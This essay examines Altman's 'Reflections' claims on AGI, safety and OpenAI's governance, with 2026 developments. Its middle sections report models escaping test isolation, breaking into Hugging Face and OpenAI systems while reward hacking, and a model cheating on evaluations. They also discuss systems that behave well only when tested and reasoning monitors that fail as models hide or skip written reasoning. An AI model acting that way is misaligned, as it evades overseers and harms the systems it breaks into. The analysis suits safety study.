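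Even a large change in programming might barely show in the statistics for a whole economy. Suppose, for illustration, that programming makes up 2% of an economy and agents halve its cost. The direct saving is 1% of output. Spread over five years, that is 0.2% a year, which economists could easily miss among the normal ups and downs. Agents will show up clearly in national statistics only when they do a large share of work in big sectors such as health care, retail and construction, or when faster research produces new goods. AI companies are also unusually easy places to introduce agents, because their main product is code, which a program can test, and their staff are keen to use agents.

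In an August 2026 interview, translated in 虎嗅's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly in 2023 and had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still handled email by copying and pasting, even though he had an agent that could do it. A month earlier, according to 凤凰网, he had divided AI products into three waves: chatbots, coding agents, and persistent agents that act as AI employees or colleagues. He expected the third wave in the near future, whereas in "Reflections" he had thought the first such agents might arrive in 2025.

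### "Very close"

Altman said on a podcast released on 28 July 2026 that AGI was very close. As 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6 could not do, but said it still lacked the ability to learn continuously from experience and to carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He also admitted that the standard for AGI had changed. He thought people at OpenAI in 2019 would have called the models of 2026 AGI.

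Given that admission, whether the January 2025 claim was right depends on what AGI means. If the traditional meaning is whatever OpenAI's researchers had in mind in 2019, then by Altman's account the company had built AGI by the summer of 2026, and he was right that it knew how. If AGI has to learn on the job as people do, OpenAI was still missing something basic 18 months after he said he was confident. The missing physical skills matter under the charter's definition, but not if the standard is a remote software engineer.

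Five weeks later OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to judge. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler 2026). Siegler thought the word had become a marketing term. Altman held much the same view, and around then called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

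Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test two generations newer than the one o3 had taken, and declared the test saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but did not claim it was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought the question couldn't be answered without a stable definition of AGI. Chollet made the same objection as Walsh in 2024. It is a strong objection to any claim that AI matches people at everything, but a weak one to a claim based on the charter's definition, because employers pay for few of the tasks an eight-year-old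 can do.

### The turn towards superintelligence

OpenAI had long described its mission in terms of AGI, and Time noticed that Altman's essay seemed to change that. The company followed through on that change. In October 2025, Altman set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. That December, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

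Altman particularly hoped that superintelligent tools would speed up scientific discovery. The most progress so far has been in mathematics. In an October 2026 interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he discussed swarms of cooperating agents and OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Most mathematicians could not achieve a result like that in a lifetime. But a superintelligence would have to far exceed people in nearly every field, and Altman had said three months earlier that OpenAI's models still could not keep learning from experience the way every human worker does.

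## Safety and governance in "Reflections"

Altman gave safety two sentences in "Reflections", apart from a remark about "the need to act with great care". He wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe is "iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world", and that OpenAI should lead the world in safety research guided by feedback from real use. He wrote more about OpenAI's governance, calling his dismissal in 2023 a failure that had led to a stronger system.

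### The case for gradual release

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system somewhat stronger than the last one, and schools, employers and governments get used to it while its abilities are still limited. Millions of users find faults in the system and ways to abuse it that no tester thought of. OpenAI fixes what it can and applies the lessons to the next system.

This works only if faults show up in use, cause damage that can be repaired, and resemble the faults of the next system. OpenAI also needs enough time between releases to fix them.

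Bloomberg asked Altman whether his sense of the dangers had changed. He still expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and he thought the long-term risks were real but hard to imagine precisely. But he believed "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". "Reflections" had called gradual release only the "best" way. Calling it the only way is a much stronger claim, because it implies that holding a model back would not help.

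Two OpenAI documents make the case for gradual release more carefully than "Reflections" does. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions more time to understand and regulate AI than a sudden release would. It adds that OpenAI might change course if releases began to help malicious users or speed up an unsafe race. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains why the company had become more willing to release models. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it expected AGI to come as a sudden jump. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point on a continuous path, so developers could learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI also promised to use several layers of safeguards so that one failure would not be a disaster.

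### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz thought two sentences were far too few for a company that claimed a direct path to AGI. "The silence is deafening," he wrote. A short passage in an anniversary essay is weak evidence of what a company does, but Bloomberg had asked Altman directly and got little more. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI's actions didn't support even the two sentences, and that the company had lost almost all of its senior safety researchers.

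Mowshowitz also argued that gradual release drives the race forward, as well as dulling people's attention. Rivals learn from each successful product what is possible and what customers will pay for. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Even so, he guessed that gradual release had been better for safety than the alternative, "at least up until this point". If OpenAI had kept its models secret until it had a far stronger one, outside researchers and governments would have had much less warning.

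His main disagreement with Altman was that he did not believe developers could align superintelligence mainly by reacting to problems in present systems. A common reason for this worry is that overseers usually catch a weak system that deceives them, so developers can train it to stop, but a much stronger system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Its test results would look the same as those of a safe system, and its first visible failure might be too large to repair.

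The best reply is that on a continuous path, some systems will deceive people clumsily before any can do it well, which would give developers a warning. How useful that warning is depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts and whether anyone acts on it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Models that should have been cut off from the internet got online, worked together and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

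Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Iterative deployment could not have helped much with this model, because it had no public users. Experience with released products had given OpenAI strong safeguards, but it had not switched them on for these tests, where it badly needed them. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

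OpenAI's rules had a similar gap. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, required safeguards before release for models rated "High", and also during development for models rated "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company first rated a model "Critical" in September 2026, when it gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity.

OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it installed afterwards would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

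The underlying fault was that the models were trying to cheat on the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. In an example from a decade earlier, a game-playing program learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing a boat race. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the incident, had tried to cheat so often that METR could not measure its abilities with confidence.

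On this point the evidence favours Altman, because weaker systems did show the fault. But the fault had been known for ten years and still remained, and it did more damage as the models became more capable. The incident cannot settle Mowshowitz's claim about superintelligence, since none of these models was superintelligent.

### Pauses and a warning from the chief scientist

OpenAI responded by slowing down, a step Altman had not mentioned in January 2025. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. This monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work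 being monitored.

OpenAI had learned from the July incident, but these measures were not enough. In September, agents escaped from a test environment again and OpenAI paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

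Much of his concern was about OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In training, OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so a model gains nothing directly by hiding a bad plan there. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without written reasoning.

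This is the best evidence from 2026 for Mowshowitz's main objection. The method worked on weaker models and is losing its value partly because the models have become stronger. Pachocki thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. He did not conclude that all development should stop.

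By November, OpenAI was applying safeguards long before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* then divided the company's precautions into three stages: research, internal use and public release, which is still gradual. Training now takes place offline, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

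### The call for shared limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

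They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to measure on a fixed set of texts, but it misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to use tools and work for days on a cyberattack.

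A week later, on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". Sanders quotes him as saying that limits on its speed and extent seemed more important than letting everybody use new models before OpenAI used them for automated research. Stanciuc reports that Altman, a "natural-born" accelerationist, reached this conclusion with regret. His view is hard to reconcile with his claim that shipping products is the only way to deal with long-term risks.

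In *Governance of Superintelligence*, an OpenAI post from May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities. They also wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. Altman therefore knew of an alternative to shipping and learning when he wrote "Reflections", but he left it out.

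Mowshowitz's point about the race also looks stronger after 2026. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and it wanted common rules so that careful companies would not fall behind. This shows that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, but not that gradual release caused the competition, since investors and governments were also pushing for speed. Companies can still slow down alone despite the competition. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

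### The board dispute

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On Sunday night it named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and by late Tuesday Altman had a deal to return under a mostly new board.

In "Reflections", Altman called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" and wrote that nobody had been able to get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. In a much fuller explanation to Bloomberg, he said he had objected to what he saw as conflicts of interest and other problematic behaviour by some board members, and that those members had resented how he tried to remove them. He denied doing anything "sneaky", saying that OpenAI had been moving fast and the board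 "did not understand the full picture".

Altman was angriest about the Sunday when, by his account, board members told him all day that he was coming back and then announced Shear's appointment. He called this "real deception". But he said he had first demanded that the whole board resign, and that he now wished he had taken a different approach. He respected the old board's sincerity about the dangers of AGI, though he rejected its conclusions and actions.

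Mowshowitz rejected this version of the weekend. He argued that Altman and his allies had set public deadlines that the board could not meet, while threatening to destroy the company. He wrote that the board chose Shear because it still meant to bring Altman back and Shear was willing to help. He also thought it likely that Altman had lied to board members about one another to win a majority. Altman's words to Bloomberg show that he was trying to remove more than one member, but they do not prove that he lied.

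Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, made similar allegations on a podcast in May 2024. She said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had lied to other directors to try to push her out. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman told Bloomberg he remembered that episode differently.

The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders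 cannot check how the lawyers weighed the accusations. Mowshowitz accused Altman of sweeping the investigation under the rug.

More evidence came from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sutskever testified in October 2025. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then regretted it. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He also testified that most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that he had not checked some of it with the people involved, and that the board had rushed the process.

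His testimony supports the view that the directors had a real complaint about honesty and that the dismissal was not simply a panic about AGI, though it does not establish that each accusation was true. It also fits much of the WilmerHale summary, because a breakdown of trust and a memo alleging dishonesty can be parts of the same dispute. But trust and safety are hard to separate in this case, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company's safety work.

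### Control of the company

Since 2019, OpenAI had run a commercial company under the control of its nonprofit. Investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. The dispute showed that this arrangement was weak in practice, because the board could legally dismiss Altman but could not keep the employees without him.

On 27 December 2024, nine days before "Reflections", OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education, but it would have lost control of the company. Altman praised OpenAI's stronger governance just after the company had proposed to remove its most unusual safeguard, the nonprofit's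 control. Mowshowitz pointed out that Altman wrote that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company" while trying to turn it into one.

OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October it completed a revised version, which removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

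The attorneys general obtained several conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

This partly supports Altman's claim. Compared with 2023, OpenAI has a larger board and a safety committee with a defined power to stop releases, and it has made commitments to state officials who can enforce them. But it had planned to give up the nonprofit's control until those officials intervened. Nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Most of the foundation's wealth is in the company's shares, so delaying a profitable model would cost the foundation money too.

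Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject these recommendations, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee. In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial in which outside organisations will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

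The events of 2026 reflect poorly on the new system. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, but the people who needed that information did not get it. In its August posts about the incident and the first pause, OpenAI explained which teams must halt a dangerous run, but did not mention any part played by the directors or their safety committee. The directors may have pressed for the pause in private. If they did not, the decision to slow down came from the managers responsible for developing the models.
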